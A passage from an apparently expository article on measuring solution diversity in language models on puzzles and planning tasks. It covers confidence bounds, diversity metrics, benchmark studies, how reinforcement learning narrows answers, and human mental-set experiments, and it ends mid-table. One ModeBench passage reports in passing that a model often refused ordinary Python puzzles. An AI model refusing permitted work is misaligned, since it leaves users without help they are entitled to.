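The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If p were above this limit, n runs without S would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this limit a 95% confidence bound.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. They took it from the statistician Hanley and stated it for groups of more than 30 patients. The exact formula is better for smaller groups.

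| Runs without S | Upper limit on p |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 320 | 0.9% |

An agent that omits the small-first plan in 320 runs may therefore still produce it about 0.9% of the time, or about 9,000 times in a million runs. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs at least 299 runs in which the plan never appears. By the same calculation, a model that fails all 25 attempts at a river-crossing instance could still have a success rate of 11%.

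The bound assumes that the runs are independent and that p stays the same across runs. A language model set to choose the most probable next token every time will tend to repeat the same answer, and 320 copies of one answer provide little more evidence than a single run. Successive answers in one conversation aren't independent either, because the earlier answers are part of the model's input. The bound applies only to the prompt, settings and model version that the evaluator used.

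An evaluator who checks many strategies needs a higher limit for each one, since each separate limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. Dividing the 5% among all seven classes on the unordered jug list raises each limit from 3/n to about 4.9/n. After 320 runs, the limit for any class that has not appeared is 1.5% instead of 0.9%.

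## How much of a known solution set language models produce

An upper limit on how often an agent produces one strategy shows little about how often it produces the others on the list. It may produce all of them, or repeat a single one in almost every run. To find out, researchers give a language model the same puzzle many times, discard the wrong answers, and compare the correct ones with each other and with a list of known solutions.

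### Four measures

Suppose a puzzle has M solutions, and let q₁, q₂, …, q_M be the shares of an agent's correct answers that give each one.

- *Coverage* is, as before, the share of the solutions found at least once. If the agent gives n correct answers independently, its expected coverage is the average of 1 − (1 − qᵢ)ⁿ over all M solutions.
- The *chance that two correct answers differ* is 1 − Σqᵢ².
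- The *effective number of solutions* is 1/Σqᵢ². An agent that spreads its answers evenly over m solutions has an effective number of m.
- *Normalised entropy* is −Σqᵢ log₂ qᵢ divided by log₂ M. It is 0 if the agent always gives the same solution and 1 if it gives all of them equally often.

The table applies these measures to three agents on a puzzle with four solutions.

| Shares of the four solutions | Expected coverage, 8 answers | Expected coverage, 32 answers | Effective number | Chance that two differ | Normalised entropy |
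|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 50% | 85% | 1.37 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 50% | 50% | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 each | 90% | 100% | 4 | 0.75 | 1 |

In 32 answers, the first agent is almost certain to give its most frequent solution and has a 1 − 0.95³², or 81%, chance of giving each of the others. Its expected coverage is therefore (1 + 3 × 0.81)/4, or about 85%. But the sum of its squared shares is 0.85² + 3 × 0.05² = 0.73, so its effective number is only 1/0.73 = 1.37. The second agent never gives two of the solutions, yet it scores as more varied on the other three measures. The first agent is better for someone who can collect dozens of answers, while the second is better for someone who will ask only two or three times.

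Coverage also depends on accuracy. If half of the first agent's 32 answers are wrong on average, its expected coverage falls from 85% to 67%. The other measures stay the same because they don't account for wrong answers.

Like coverage, the other three measures depend on the sameness relation. An agent that picks evenly among the fourteen jug plans has an effective number of 14 and a normalised entropy of 1. If the evaluator ignores superfluous steps and counts only the large-first and small-first strategies, the same agent has shares of 13/14 and 1/14. Its effective number falls to 1.15 and its normalised entropy to 0.37.

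### People and models on the same puzzles

Wang and colleagues at Stanford University used 100 of their 270 puzzles to compare people with models, and the other 170 to test whether how a puzzle is presented changes the answers. The set of 100 had five kinds of puzzle, with 20 of each. In the Minesweeper puzzles, the solver names a hidden cell that the clues prove to be safe or prove to hold a mine. In the Sudoku puzzles, the solver finds a cell where a given digit can legally go.

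A group of 104 people attempted all 100 puzzles, and a separate group of 417 worked on the presentation tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered each puzzle 100 times in separate runs. The puzzles were easy enough that people solved 90.5% of them and at least 98% of the models' answers were valid. Under the instructions, one correct answer was enough.

The table shows the average normalised entropy of the correct answers.

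| Puzzle | People | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Maze | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Rooks | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Minesweeper | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Sudoku | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| **Average** | **0.82** | **0.29** | **0.48** | **0.45** |

People gave more varied answers than the models in every puzzle family. The gap is small in arithmetic, where Gemini's answers were nearly as varied as people's, and very large in Sudoku, where GPT chose the same cell almost every time. For a puzzle with five solutions, an entropy of 0.03 means that about 99 of 100 answers are the same. Two models had the same most common solution on 54% to 68% of the puzzles, depending on the pair, while people and a model had the same one on 43%.

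Raising the models' reasoning effort from low to medium did not consistently make their answers more varied. Neither did asking them to answer as a human participant would.

The presentation tests changed how a puzzle looked without changing its solutions. In one test, Wang and colleagues outlined in gold about half of the valid cells on a Minesweeper or Sudoku board and an equal number of invalid cells. In another, they flipped the board left to right, top to bottom, or both, then mapped the answers back to the original cells.

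| Effect | People | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining: increase in outlined answers, as a share of the largest possible increase | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Reflection: share of the answer distribution that moved to other solutions | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The models almost always chose an outlined cell, while people did this much less consistently. Some of the human change under reflection is probably sampling noise, since only 6 of 30 comparisons were statistically significant for people, against 28 of 30 for each model. The models' choices may change under reflection because they choose by position, for instance by taking the first legal cell they come to, and a reflection puts a different solution in that position.

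These results limit what an evaluator can conclude from a solution's absence. GPT's answers to a Sudoku board and to its mirror image had almost no solutions in common, so a solution missing from 100 answers to the original board may be the usual answer to the mirrored one. The 3/n bound therefore applies only to the original board.

### Many people against one model

The study doesn't show that one person gives more varied solutions than one model, because it compares a population with a single system. Each person answered a main puzzle once, while each model answered it 100 times. If each person would always give the same solution to a given puzzle, but different people preferred different solutions, human entropy would be high even though each individual was as repetitive as a model.

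Some evidence suggests that individual habits contribute. Wang and colleagues had people solve two unrelated puzzles in a row, and in all ten pairs they tested, people's answers to the first puzzle helped predict their answers to the second. They describe this as an influence of the earlier puzzle, but stable habits, such as always starting in the top left corner, would produce the same pattern. Giving the same person the same puzzle on several occasions would help separate the two explanations, although the person might remember the earlier answer.

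People also had up to four tries at each puzzle, with feedback after a wrong answer, while the models had only one try. In the presentation tests, 11% to 24% of people's correct answers, depending on the test, came after at least one wrong attempt. Having an answer rejected may have led some people to a less obvious solution.

Pooling several models might make the comparison fairer. The entropy of an even mix of two distributions is their average entropy plus the square of their Jensen–Shannon distance, which Wang and colleagues report for each pair of models. Given those distances, no even mix of two of their models could have an average normalised entropy above about 0.7, which is much higher than any model achieved alone but still below the 0.82 for people.

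For some purposes, the unequal comparison is the relevant one. If a thousand people ask the same model to solve a problem instead of solving it themselves, the variety of their answers depends on how much the model's answers vary over a thousand runs. It doesn't matter whether each person would have repeated the same answer over many attempts.

### Seven models on ModeBench

ModeBench, a benchmark by d'Aliberti and colleagues, has five kinds of problem. The table's last column gives the average number of known solutions at the easiest of the benchmark's five difficulty levels.

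| Domain | Task | Two answers are the same solution if they have the same | Known solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Fill in missing colours so that no two linked points match | colours | 6.3 |
| Countdown | Combine given numbers to make a target | calculation, apart from the order of terms in a sum or product | 4.5 |
| Python | Write a one-line function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers, other than 1 and the number itself | four divisors | 229 |
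| MathIR | Solve an equation with up to four operations from a menu | sequence of equations | 5 |
| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients for a snack that meets nutritional targets | set of ingredients | 18.2 |

The study collected eight answers per problem from each of seven frontier models, using 128 problems per domain at each of the first three levels. The prompts asked for only one answer. In the next table, the first two columns of figures average the domains and levels where every model gave enough correct answers. The last two leave out the Python problems because one model often refused them.

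| Model | Chance that two correct answers differ | Effective number | Solutions in 8 answers, Level 1 | Solutions in 8 answers, Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.32 | 1.47 | 2.16 | 1.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.30 | 1.43 | 2.26 | 1.79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26 | 1.36 | 2.00 | 1.62 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.24 | 1.31 | 2.12 | 1.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.23 | 1.29 | 1.90 | 1.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.22 | 1.27 | 1.70 | 1.56 |
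| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 1.35 |

Excluding the Python problems, every model solved at least 97% of the problems at each level in eight attempts, so the low figures aren't due to a lack of correct answers. On the Level 3 graph problems, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were correct, but 95% of the pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. If the model had chosen evenly among the colourings, about 19% of the pairs would have been identical. d'Aliberti and colleagues advise against ranking the models by their averages, because the order depends on which problems the averages include.

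Eight answers is a small sample, so they also asked GPT-5.6 Sol for 512 answers to each of 480 problems. The next table gives the average number of different solutions the model found in the four domains with reported counts.

| Domain | Known solutions | Found in 512 answers, Levels 1 / 2 / 3 | Gain from the last 256 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | about 6 at Level 1 | 2.53 / 2.63 / 1.72 | 0.14 to 0.27 |
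| MathIR | at least 5 | 1.91 / 1.00 / 0.97 | about 0 at Levels 2 and 3 |
| Python | about 222 / 336 / 355 | 3.75 / 1.44 / 1.34 | at most 0.07 at Levels 2 and 3 |
| PantryPlan | about 16 to 17 | between 4.88 and 6.91 | 0.6 to 0.7 |

Only in PantryPlan was the model still finding new solutions at a noticeable rate. The MathIR result is less certain than it appears because the standard prompts include guidance on the order of operations. When d'Aliberti and colleagues removed that guidance on 16 problems per level, GPT-5.6 Sol found about 0.9 more solutions per eight correct answers at both Level 2 and Level 3.

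The Python result depends heavily on which solutions count as the same. In one problem, the function must return a nontrivial divisor of each of 18, 82, 91 and 93. There are four choices for 18 and two for each of the others, which gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 solutions. The paper also tries a coarser rule that treats a divisor and its partner as the same, such as 2 and 41 for 82. Under that rule, the only remaining choice is between 2 × 9 and 3 × 6 for 18, so the 32 solutions become two. A model that gave two of the 32 would cover 6% under the first rule and could cover 100% under the second.

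Raising the *temperature*, which makes a model choose less likely words more often, gave mixed results. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol found 0.67 solutions per eight answers at the lowest setting and 1.15 at the highest, while the share of correct answers fell from 62% to 56%. Kimi K3 found fewer solutions at a higher temperature because most of its answers reached the length limit. Combining answers from two models helped more reliably. For all 21 pairs, four answers from each model contained more solutions than the average of the two models' eight-answer sets, although the gain was at most 0.27 solutions.

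### What survives an incomplete catalogue

ModeBench's catalogues contain only valid solutions but may omit some. One of d'Aliberti and colleagues' MathIR problems is small enough to check by hand. The equation is x/2 − 9 = −1, and the menu has six operations, each applied to both sides:

- multiply by 2, or divide by 2
- add 9, or subtract 9
- add 18, or add 1

The model chooses up to four operations, must end with x alone on one side, and may not return to an earlier equation. This is a planning task with a cost bound of 4 that allows only loopless plans. There are nine:

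| Length | Plans |
|---|---|
| 2 | add 9, double; double, add 18 |
| 3 | subtract 9, add 18, double; add 18, subtract 9, double; double, add 9, add 9 |
| 4 | add 18, double, subtract 9, subtract 9; subtract 9, double, add 18, add 18; double, add 9, add 18, subtract 9; double, subtract 9, add 18, add 9 |

This problem has nine solutions under the rules in the prompt, but the catalogue lists five for every Level 1 problem, so it omits four. A model that gave two solutions would appear to cover 40% of them, but the true figure is 22%. As in the jug task, most of the solutions are detours. Seven of the nine are longer plans that contain all the actions of a two-step plan, so the subset list has only two entries. GPT-5.6 Sol found an average of 1.91 solutions to the Level 1 problems. If the other problems resemble this one and those solutions were the two-step plans, it found nearly everything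 on the subset list.

Several claims hold even if the catalogue has gaps:

- The chance that two correct answers differ and the effective number need only the model's answers and a program that identifies each solution. They don't use the catalogue.
- The number of different solutions found in 512 answers doesn't use it either.
- If a model finds two solutions and the catalogue has five valid ones, the model has missed at least three.
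- The number of solutions found, divided by the number in the catalogue, is an upper limit on coverage, because missing entries can only make the true total larger.

Calculating normalised entropy requires the true number of solutions, M. If the list of solutions is incomplete, dividing by log₂ M makes the model's answers look more varied than they are. Wang and colleagues can use this measure because they enumerated the solutions to every puzzle.

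### Why more answers add so little

In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain sets of observations that each had several possible explanations, and listed all the explanations that fit. In one kind of problem, the model infers which variables affect which others from experimental results. In another, it finds logical rules that fit observations about inherited traits. In a third, it sees a pile of blocks from above and proposes how the blocks are stacked.

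In the block task, every valid reconstruction can be listed. Blocks can't float, so the heights of the occupied columns determine the whole structure. With K layers available and c occupied columns, there are exactly Kᶜ reconstructions. With three layers, three columns give 27 reconstructions and five columns give 243.

They score a set of N proposals in three ways:

- *Validity* is the share of the N proposals that fit the observations.
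- *Uniqueness* is the share of the N proposals that don't repeat an earlier one.
- *Recovery* is the number of different valid proposals divided by the number of explanations on the list, which makes it the same as coverage.

In most experiments, the number of proposals, N, equals the number of explanations on the list. If a model makes 27 proposals for a pile with 27 reconstructions, and 18 are valid but only 6 of those are distinct, its validity is 67% and its recovery is 22%. An agent that picked each proposal at random from the valid explanations would recover only about 63% of a long list, because some picks would be repeats. An agent that kept track of its earlier proposals could recover the whole list. Chen and colleagues describe their samples as independent, but their task definitions also give the model its earlier proposals, so the fair standard may be closer to 100%.

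The tested models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, often maintained high validity while uniqueness and recovery fell as the lists grew longer. These models are older than those in the other two studies, but the paper's explanation applies to any agent that strongly favours a few solutions.

Suppose K favourite solutions receive a total share α of an agent's answers. After N independent answers, the expected number of different solutions is at most

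K + N(1 − α)

Suppose an agent gives one of its K favourite solutions with probability α and some other solution with probability 1 − α. With 100 solutions, three favourites and α = 0.99, it can expect to find at most four different solutions in 100 answers, the three favourites and one other. It needs at least 4,700 answers to expect 50 different solutions. If it gives a particular solution once in a million answers on average, it needs about three million answers to find that solution with 95% confidence. It never finds a solution that has zero probability.

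This argument doesn't show that language models have such strong favourites, but the 512-answer test on ModeBench fits it. On the graph problems, the last doubling, from 256 to 512 answers, added at most 0.27 colourings. At Level 1, the model still lacked about 3.7 of the known colourings. If each further doubling also added 0.27, finding the rest would take about 14 more doublings, or over 8 million answers per problem. This rough extrapolation shows why sampling more answers is a poor way to complete the list.

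### How training can narrow the answers

One possible cause of these favourites is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks a model's answers during training and rewards all correct ones equally. d'Aliberti and colleagues argue that equal rewards don't keep the solutions in balance, because training can reward only the answers that the model happens to give.

In Dr. GRPO, one of the methods tested, the model gives 16 answers to a problem, and training strengthens or weakens each according to its reward minus the group's average. Suppose eight answers are correct, and six of them give solution A while two give solution B. The average reward is 0.5, so each correct answer gets a push of +0.5. Solution A gets a total push of 3, solution B gets 1, and a solution the model didn't sample gets none. A is then likely to take an even larger share of the answers in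 the next round, and training has almost no chance to strengthen a solution once it becomes rare.

One study trained small open models and compared their answers before and after. For a model with 3 billion parameters, variety fell in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered three training methods in each of five domains. This model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before training, but as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO.

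Their remedy is to *replay* stored solutions. The program saves one example of each different solution the model finds to a training problem, up to 16 per problem. It then keeps training the model on the saved examples, weighting each solution equally however often the model found it. The model therefore still trains on solutions it has stopped giving.

The researchers added replay to two training methods for each of three small models. In all six cases, the average share of test problems solved within eight attempts rose by 13 to 44 percentage points, and the average chance that two correct answers differ rose by 0.05 to 0.30. Some of the ordinary runs learned poorly, which makes replay look better, so the researchers also tuned the ordinary training for accuracy. Replay still gave much more varied answers in the two domains where they report that comparison. When they weighted the saved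 solutions by how often the model had found them, instead of equally, a model with 0.5 billion parameters produced about 0.3 fewer extra solutions per problem, with no clear difference in accuracy.

They then tested whether the variety was useful by withdrawing an option, such as a colour or an ingredient, after the model had answered. In graph colouring, when models had given four correct answers, those trained with replay on top of Dr. GRPO were about 20 percentage points more likely to have one that still worked. The gain was 8 to 10 points in Countdown, Python and PantryPlan, and close to zero in MathIR.

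Replay can only preserve solutions the model has already found in training. The training experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters. They show that this kind of training can narrow a model's answers, but they don't establish that such training caused the concentration in the seven frontier models.

### From puzzles to planning

Two of these tests, MathIR and Wang and colleagues' mazes, already involve planning. The list of all shortest paths through a maze is its top-quality set when the cost bound equals the optimal cost. The models gave less varied answers than people did, but the listed paths they left out were not worse plans, since all the listed paths were equally short. Both people and models preferred paths with fewer turns, although turns don't count toward a path's cost.

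The mazes are much smaller than most tasks that planners are built for. Their shortest paths are 8 to 13 moves long, and each maze has at most eight shortest paths. None of the three studies tested language models on the competition domains used to compare planners, or scored them against top-k sets there, so the results don't show how often a model finds any valid plan in those domains. The success rate matters because the measures of concentration need at least two correct answers to the same task. A model that rarely succeeds would produce too few correct plans to show whether it produces one more often than the others.

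When a model succeeds on larger tasks, there is reason to expect its answers to concentrate on some of the valid solutions. This concentration appeared in finished assignments and in sequences of actions, and in both studies of current frontier models. Its strength is harder to predict because it varied greatly between domains and changed with the puzzle's wording and layout.

Coverage figures from the puzzles don't carry over to planning tasks. In the delivery task with 6,602,112 optimal plans, 512 different correct answers would cover less than 0.01% of the top-quality list, but either 50% or 100% of the unordered list, which has only two entries. To compare a model's coverage on planning tasks with its coverage on puzzles, an evaluator would first have to choose relations that leave lists of similar length and meaning.

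## Whether a missed solution was out of reach or only not chosen

A complete list can show that an agent never gave the small-first jug plan, but not whether it could have. The difference matters for changing the agent's behaviour, because an agent that can't work out the plan needs training or a better method, while one that just prefers another plan may need only a different prompt.

An evaluator who knows every valid plan can also change the task so that only the plan the agent missed still works, and see whether the agent finds it. Thirteen of the fourteen jug plans of at most eight steps use "fill large", so forbidding that action leaves only the small-first plan. Telling the agent to start with the small jug would not isolate that plan, because three of the four plans that start this way are versions of the large-first plan. Without the complete list, an evaluator couldn't be sure which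 instruction leaves only the missed plan.

### Water jars and chess positions

Psychologists used tests of this kind on people long before language models existed. In 1942 Abraham Luchins asked volunteers to measure amounts of water with three imaginary jars. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) gives the example of jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units and a goal of 100. The solver fills the largest jar, then pours off 21 units once and 3 units twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100.

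*Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) summarises Luchins's water-jar experiment. Participants first solved five problems with the same long method, then got two problems that also had a shorter solution. For example, with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units, they could reach a goal of 20 by 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 or by 23 − 3. Over 80% of the participants kept to the long method. This doesn't show whether they could have found the short one, so Luchins added a problem that only the short method solves. 64% of the practised participants failed it, compared with only 5% of a control group that had skipped the five practice problems.

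The control group shows that ordinary participants could find the short method. But many of the participants who had practised failed to find it even when no other method worked, so for them it was out of reach at that moment, not just unattractive. The solutions a person can reach depend partly on what they have just been doing. Crooks and McNeil later varied the number of practice problems from 0 to 40 and found that flexibility fell steadily as practice increased.

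Bilalić and colleagues looked for the same effect in chess experts. They asked players to find the shortest win, with no time limit, in a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was the "smothered mate", a five-move pattern that young players learn, and the other was a less familiar mate in three. Players who missed the three-move mate then saw a second position, with one bishop on a different square so that the smothered mate no longer worked. A separate group of weaker players saw only this second position.

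| Experts | Found the shorter mate when both were possible | Weaker players | Found it when it was the only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 100% | – | – |
| International Masters | 50% | Class A | 63% |
| Masters | 18% | Class B | 13% |
| Candidate Masters | 0% | Class C | 0% |

Every expert who had missed the shorter mate found it in the second position. The familiar mate had lowered the experts' performance to roughly that of players three standard deviations below them in skill. Twelve other experts, who saw both solutions, underestimated this effect. They predicted that 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one, but none did.

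The second position removed the rival solution without hinting at the shorter mate. However, the experts had all studied a nearly identical board first, so some may have benefited from the extra time. An earlier experiment by Saariluoma, which Bilalić and colleagues also describe, avoids this problem by using two matched groups of six players. Only 11% of the solutions chosen were the best one when a familiar but inferior solution was available, while 69% of the players found the best one without that alternative.

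The players who missed the shorter mate all kept searching for something better after spotting the smothered mate, and they searched for about as long as those who found it, typically 7 to 10 seconds. In a companion study, *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) tracked the eye movements of expert players who had found one solution and said they were looking for a better one. The players' eyes kept returning to the parts of the board that mattered for the first solution. A player's report of having looked for alternatives is therefore weak evidence of how seriously they considered any.

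Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, tried a similar design on three language models that are now old. They used sums with either a long or a short route to the answer and varied which type came first. There were only six problems of each type, so one more correct answer moved a score by 17 percentage points. The scores were therefore too coarse to show whether earlier problems had blocked the short route.

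### Clues that leave one solution

Hou and Tang targeted every solution on their lists. They used 72 symbolic puzzles, where five entities take five different values, and 48 puzzles adapted from ZebraLogic, a collection of logic grid puzzles in ordinary English. They removed clues from the ZebraLogic puzzles until each had two, three or four solutions. Their three main models were Qwen3-1.7B, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct (OLMo for short) and gpt-oss-20b, and they also ran some of the tests on the larger gpt-oss-120b.

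A smaller puzzle shows how the test works. Ann, Bob and Cat each take one of three rooms, and Bob can't have room 3. There are four solutions:

| Solution | Ann | Bob | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a model almost always answers B and hardly ever C. The evaluator adds the clue "Cat has room 2", which only C satisfies, and asks again.

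In the unaided test, each model gave 32 answers to each puzzle, and its most frequent valid answer was its *default*. On symbolic puzzles with two solutions, the default made up 78% to 88% of the valid answers. If a model chose between the two at random with equal probability, its most frequent answer would make up about 57%, slightly more than half because one solution usually comes up more often by chance. With six solutions, the default made up 58% to 72%, compared with 26% for random choice. Any two of the three main models had the same default on 63% to 81% of the symbolic puzzles, compared with about 30% expected by chance.

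The models almost always gave a rare solution when a clue pointed to it. On the six-solution puzzles, the solution that comes last in a simple alphabetical search made up only 4% to 10% of the answers given without added clues. With clues, average success was 95% to 100% for every position in that order. On the ZebraLogic puzzles it ranged from 77% to 100%, and for each of the three main models, success on the other solutions was within about 2 percentage points of success on the default solution.

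The obvious objection is that a clue makes the puzzle easier. In the room puzzle, once the solver knows that Cat has room 2, Bob must get room 1 because he can't have room 3, and Ann gets the room that is left. The solver never has to choose between solutions, which the unaided model did so unevenly. In Hou and Tang's symbolic puzzles, one added fact was enough for 197 of the 288 solutions, and the rest needed two or three.

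A model could therefore pass this test without having considered more than one solution to the original puzzle. But the test does rule out the possibility that the models avoided some solutions because they were harder to work out, since success with clues was no lower for those solutions.

Hou and Tang also tested whether repetition blocks the alternatives, as practice did for Luchins's participants. They left one of OLMo's earlier answers in the conversation and asked again. The model became 15 percentage points more likely to repeat that answer when it was the model's most probable one, and 33 points more likely when it was a less usual one. When clues pointed to the other solutions, the success rate changed by less than 1 point. A single earlier answer is much weaker practice than five problems in a row, so this result doesn't rule out that a language model can get stuck in the same way.

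### Why one solution becomes the default

If the rare solutions are no harder to complete, something else must determine which solution becomes the default. Hou and Tang propose that the models behave as if they searched in a fixed order and reported the first complete solution they found. Such a search fills in one entity at a time, tries values in the order the puzzle states them, and backs up when nothing fits.

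Which solution a search finds first depends on which entity it places first. In the room puzzle, a search in name order puts Ann in room 1, Bob in room 2 and Cat in room 3, which is solution A. A search that starts with the entity with the fewest options puts Bob, who has only two, in room 1, then Ann in room 2 and Cat in room 3, which is solution B. Programs for solving constraint puzzles have long used the second rule because it exposes dead ends early.

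To test the idea, they drew 48 new puzzle instances, showed each in four versions, and, before the models answered, recorded what each rule predicted. Where the two rules disagreed, 42% to 48% of the three main models' answers matched the fewest-options rule and 11% to 16% matched name order. Across all versions, the fewest-options rule predicted the model's most frequent answer 63% to 69% of the time, compared with 21% for a random guess.

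The rule also predicts how the default should change when the order changes. If the room puzzle lists the rooms as 3, 2, 1, the search puts Bob in room 2, then Ann in room 3 and Cat in room 1, so the default should move from B to D. When Hou and Tang reversed the order of the values in their puzzles, the newly predicted solution gained 42 to 49 percentage points. Telling the models to follow a particular search order moved the answers by 39 to 72 points towards the solution this order reaches first.

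The rule describes the answers but not necessarily how a model reaches them. The entity with the fewest options also appears in the most facts, so a model that started with the most-mentioned name would look the same. Even a mixture of eight search rules accounted for only about half to three-quarters of the answers, and the rest looked closer to an even choice.

These results suggest a way to get other solutions without clues. Hou and Tang shuffled the labels and the order of the facts for each request, then translated the answers back. On the six-solution puzzles, this raised Qwen3-1.7B's effective number of solutions from about 2.5 to 4.6, while its share of valid answers fell only from 98.4% to 97.0%. Asking the models to pick a valid solution at random had almost no effect. The search rule explains the difference, because a model that reports the first solution it reaches will reach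 the same one again unless the order changes.

Shuffling also partly answers the objection about clues. It adds no fact that favours one solution and leaves every solution valid, so the model faces the same choice as before. If the model then gives solution C, that is stronger evidence that C was within reach than success with a clue would be. However, the shuffled puzzle is still a different prompt, and the result doesn't show that C played any part in the model's work on the original one.

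On the ZebraLogic puzzles, shuffling increased variety less than the search rules predicted. The default was still 11 to 13 percentage points more common than predicted, so the stated order can't be the only reason for the models' preferences there.

### Starting a solution and completing it

A clue tests a whole solution at once, whereas Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, split the process in two. They used Countdown problems with three or four numbers, each of which the model had to use exactly once. A program listed every solution to each problem, counting reorderings of a sum or product as the same solution. In a check of 500 problems, a second program that shared no code with the first produced identical lists. This is strong evidence that the lists are complete, but not proof, because both programs could share a mistake.

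They grouped the solutions into *families* by the first number and the first operator. For the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the target 24, the family "4 ×" includes 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. The probability of solving a problem through family b is then a product:

P(solve through b) = P(start b) × P(complete b, given that the model has started it)

A family can be missing from the correct answers because the model seldom starts it or usually fails to complete it, and a count of those answers doesn't show which.

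Zhou and Li followed two small models through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They trained one themselves with the PPO algorithm and took the other from a public series trained with GRPO. The table gives accuracy on a single attempt and coverage over 320 attempts.

| Run | Stage of training | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Before training | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| PPO | Step 50 | 5.1% | 33.7% |
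| PPO | Step 150 | 32.3% | 15.2% |
| PPO | Step 275 | 28.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | Step 25 | 12.1% | 46.7% |
| GRPO | Step 450 | 42.9% | 26.8% |

In the PPO run, coverage rose at first, then fell by two-thirds between steps 50 and 275. Zhou and Li write that accuracy rose more than fiftyfold between those two steps, but their table shows a 5.6-fold rise. A fiftyfold rise would fit a comparison with step 25, when accuracy was 0.5%. They start from step 50 because the untrained model rarely gave an answer in a usable format. The final model still has slightly higher coverage than the untrained one, so the variety it lost was variety that training had brought out earlier.

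The PPO model's coverage fell from 56.4% to 28.6% even on the 58 problems it solved at both step 50 and step 275, so forgetting how to solve the harder problems doesn't explain the whole drop.

The fall in coverage also doesn't depend on one definition of when two solutions are the same. Zhou and Li grouped the solutions in six ways, though their main text mentions only five, and coverage fell under all six.

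| Solutions grouped by | Average groups per problem | Coverage, step 50 | Coverage, step 275 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operator | 1.71 | 53.8% | 25.3% |
| Operator applied last | 1.79 | 54.8% | 24.9% |
| Whole sequence of operators | 3.08 | 42.4% | 16.3% |
| Structure of the expression | 3.75 | 41.0% | 15.9% |
| First pair evaluated | 3.99 | 36.8% | 11.7% |
| First two numbers combined | 2.49 | 48.3% | 16.7% |

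To find out which factor had changed, Zhou and Li gave the model an opening of the form "Let me try: 4 ×" and let it continue. They chose up to two families per problem from the enumerated list, including some the model rarely used. The next table gives the results at the end of each training run.

| Run | Opening supplied | Solved through the chosen family | Solved in any way |
|---|---|---|---|
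| PPO | None | 1.8% | 6.0% |
| PPO | First number and operator | 21.2% | 26.1% |
| PPO | Whole first calculation | 27.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | None | 10.4% | 43.4% |
| GRPO | First number and operator | 18.8% | 35.4% |
| GRPO | Whole first calculation | 22.5% | 33.5% |

Zhou and Li conclude that the trained models can still complete these families but have stopped starting them. Over the same training, the PPO model started fewer families, but its success at completing them from a supplied number and operator rose from 11.3% to 21.2%.

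The PPO figures overstate the contrast somewhat. Without an opening, the model solved only 6.0% of the problems in this set-up, compared with 28.5% under its usual prompt, so part of the jump from 1.8% to 21.2% may be a recovery from an unfamiliar prompt. The GRPO gain is smaller, but the opening can't have produced it simply by making the problems easier, because it lowered the model's overall solve rate while raising the rate at which the model solved problems through the chosen family.

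The results also vary between families. The PPO model used 28 families regularly at step 50 but never in 320 answers at step 275. When given the opening, the step-275 model completed 52.9% of its attempts at these families, about the same rate as at step 50. But it completed only 8.7% in a broader set of 276 families from other problems, none of which it had started unaided. For many of these, the model may have difficulty with the arithmetic as well as with choosing the opening.

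In a separate measurement that doesn't depend on what the model generates, Zhou and Li took 1,530 valid solutions and calculated the probability the PPO model assigned to each token at steps 25 and 275. The average token became about 90 times less likely up to the first operator, but only 1.3 times less likely after it. The openings also lost far more probability in total, even though the later part has more tokens.

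Prompts that only ask for variety did little here, as in Hou and Tang's study. Asking the late PPO model for a different valid method raised coverage by 1.4 percentage points. Dividing the same number of tokens evenly among the possible openings raised it by 7.7 points, but this requires a solver to identify those openings. At step 50, when the model still varied its openings on its own, the same procedure did not raise coverage.

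Training doesn't always have this effect. Hou and Tang found that the default's share for Olmo 3 7B was 70% both before and after the reinforcement learning stage. Zhou and Li likewise found only a small change in the variety of that model family's first calculations on mathematics problems.

### How much a cue gives away

Any cue rules out some wrong moves, so part of an agent's success is due to the cue. The jug task is small enough to calculate how large that part is. A blind agent picks at random among the permitted actions, except that it never returns to a state it has already visited. The table shows its chance of producing the small-first plan.

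| Added instruction | Plans left, up to 8 steps | Blind agent's chance of the small-first plan |
|---|---|---|
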